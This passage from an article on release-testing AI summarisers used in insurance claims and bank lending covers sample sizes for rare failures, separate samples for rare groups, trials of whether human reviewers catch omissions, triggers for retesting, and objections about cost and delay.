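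Testing specialists can get these numbers wrong. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The formula above gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases represent real claims. Ten reworded versions of the teacher's record do not count as ten independent cases. A set of deliberately difficult records helps developers find weaknesses, but it can't give the failure rate for ordinary claims, so the insurer needs a random sample too. The insurer also can't adjust the instructions and rerun the same 300 claims until the application passes. If an automated grader catches only 80% of omissions, a clean result supports an upper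 bound of 1.25%, not 1%.

Rare groups need their own samples. Suppose 2% of patients have records translated from another language, and the summariser omits a decisive fact from a fifth of those patients' summaries but never fails on anyone else's. Its overall failure rate is 0.4%, so it has a 30% chance of passing a random 300-case test. The sample would contain about six translated records, and six clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. To support a 1% limit for these patients, the insurer would need 300 of their records. A bank that lends to a small number of borrowers with seasonal income would likewise need a separate sample of their cases.

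### Testing the reviewer as well

The summary is only part of the process, because a nurse may catch or overlook its omissions. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a useful set-up from a British programme for medical AI. Developers ran AI alongside doctors in the usual clinical process, with anonymised patient data, without using the output to make decisions about patients. An insurer could run a similar test on closed claims.

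An insurer could give some nurses only the hospital record and others the record with a summary, and plant omissions in some of the summaries. Both groups would have the time they normally get per case. The insurer would then compare their decisions with those of clinicians who had read each record without a deadline. If the nurses caught 30 of 50 planted omissions, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%, so a small trial would give only a rough estimate. A bank could run the same comparison with loan officers who see the documents with or without the memo.

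The results would bear directly on a proposal by Mello and colleagues. Under the proposal, the professionals who review complex requests would not see AI-curated summaries or recommended denials, and insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests.

This would change the effect of an omission. If the software missed the teacher's tablets, it could not confirm that her stay met the criteria, so her claim would go to a nurse without a summary. The nurse would start from the record and might find the emergency doctor's note. The insurer would then spend some time reading, but the omission might not harm the teacher.

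But a nurse who has to rush through the record could miss the tablets even without an AI summary, so the proposal works only if insurers give reviewers more time. If a trial showed that nurses found more of the decisive facts with a summary than without one, withholding summaries would be hard to justify. Until an insurer publishes such a trial, Mello and colleagues' approach is the safer default for denials.

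### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version the deployer tested. The consultancy iason (2026), summarising a paper from the Alan Turing Institute and others, lists "continuous change without formal redevelopment" and opaque vendors among the risks of generative AI in finance. A vendor could replace the model without changing what the bank sees on screen. The deployer should therefore require notice of model changes in its contract and, if possible, keep the old version running until the new one passes.

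| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model update | A new version reports missing files less often | The full test, with fresh cases |
| New instructions, search step or fine-tuning | The search step selects fewer pages | The difficult cases first, then the full test |
| New decision rule | The insurer requires 72 hours of tablets instead of 48 | Mark the decisive facts again and retest affected claims |
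| New kind of case | The bank starts lending to farms | A separate sample of those files |
| New screen or workload | Nurses get six minutes per claim instead of ten | The test with reviewers |
| Serious error in use | A borrower finds a false figure in a memo | Trace the cause and test similar files |

Mello and colleagues recommend working with vendors to update models when coverage policies change, and collecting users' reports of hallucinations. Such reports won't reveal most omissions, so the insurer should also compare a random sample of recent summaries with the full records every month, including summaries for refused claims that nobody appealed.

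### Objections to a release test

Testing takes staff time that many companies lack. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* links to a 44-bank study in which model-risk teams faced a growing AI workload with flat resources. A serious claims test would also take much longer than SoftServe's, which took about 30 hours. If two clinicians each need an hour and a half per record, 300 records take 900 hours. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could justify that, because a summary that saves ten minutes per claim would save about 16,700 hours. An insurer with 5,000 claims would save only about 830 hours, less than one full test would take. Small insurers could share the expense of a common set of test cases, but each would still have to check its own search step, rules and staff.

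The US model validation guidance that the OCC (2026) and its fellow agencies issued excludes generative AI and is not enforceable, so a bank can follow it fully without testing a credit memo. Banks could still reasonably object that they already validate their models under this guidance. The release test need not repeat the validation of a scoring model, and a bank that already checks extracted incomes against pay stubs should reuse those results. The test will overlap more with existing work at banks that have chosen to validate their language models.

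A test can also give false reassurance if its cases are too easy. Choong and colleagues suggest that unrealistic scenarios and overly clean data partly explain why AI often performs worse in practice than in the laboratory. Thirteen of the 17 participants in the Singapore pilot had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Recent real files are better than invented ones, but they can't represent a recession or a new billing rule. That is a good reason to keep testing after release, but not to skip the first test, since an application that fails on old files is unlikely to do better on new ones.

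Delay is the drawback of testing that is hardest to dismiss. If TD's mortgage agent does cut 15 hours of work to three minutes, every month of testing keeps applicants waiting longer than necessary. Patients waiting for treatment approval may be harmed by the delay. Deployers can reduce it by running the application alongside staff during the test and releasing the safest functions first. An insurer could test and release software that approves clearly allowable requests while it continues to test summaries for harder cases. Those cases would still take longer, but a quick wrong denial can take a patient months to overturn, as in van Terheyden's seven-month dispute over a blood test.
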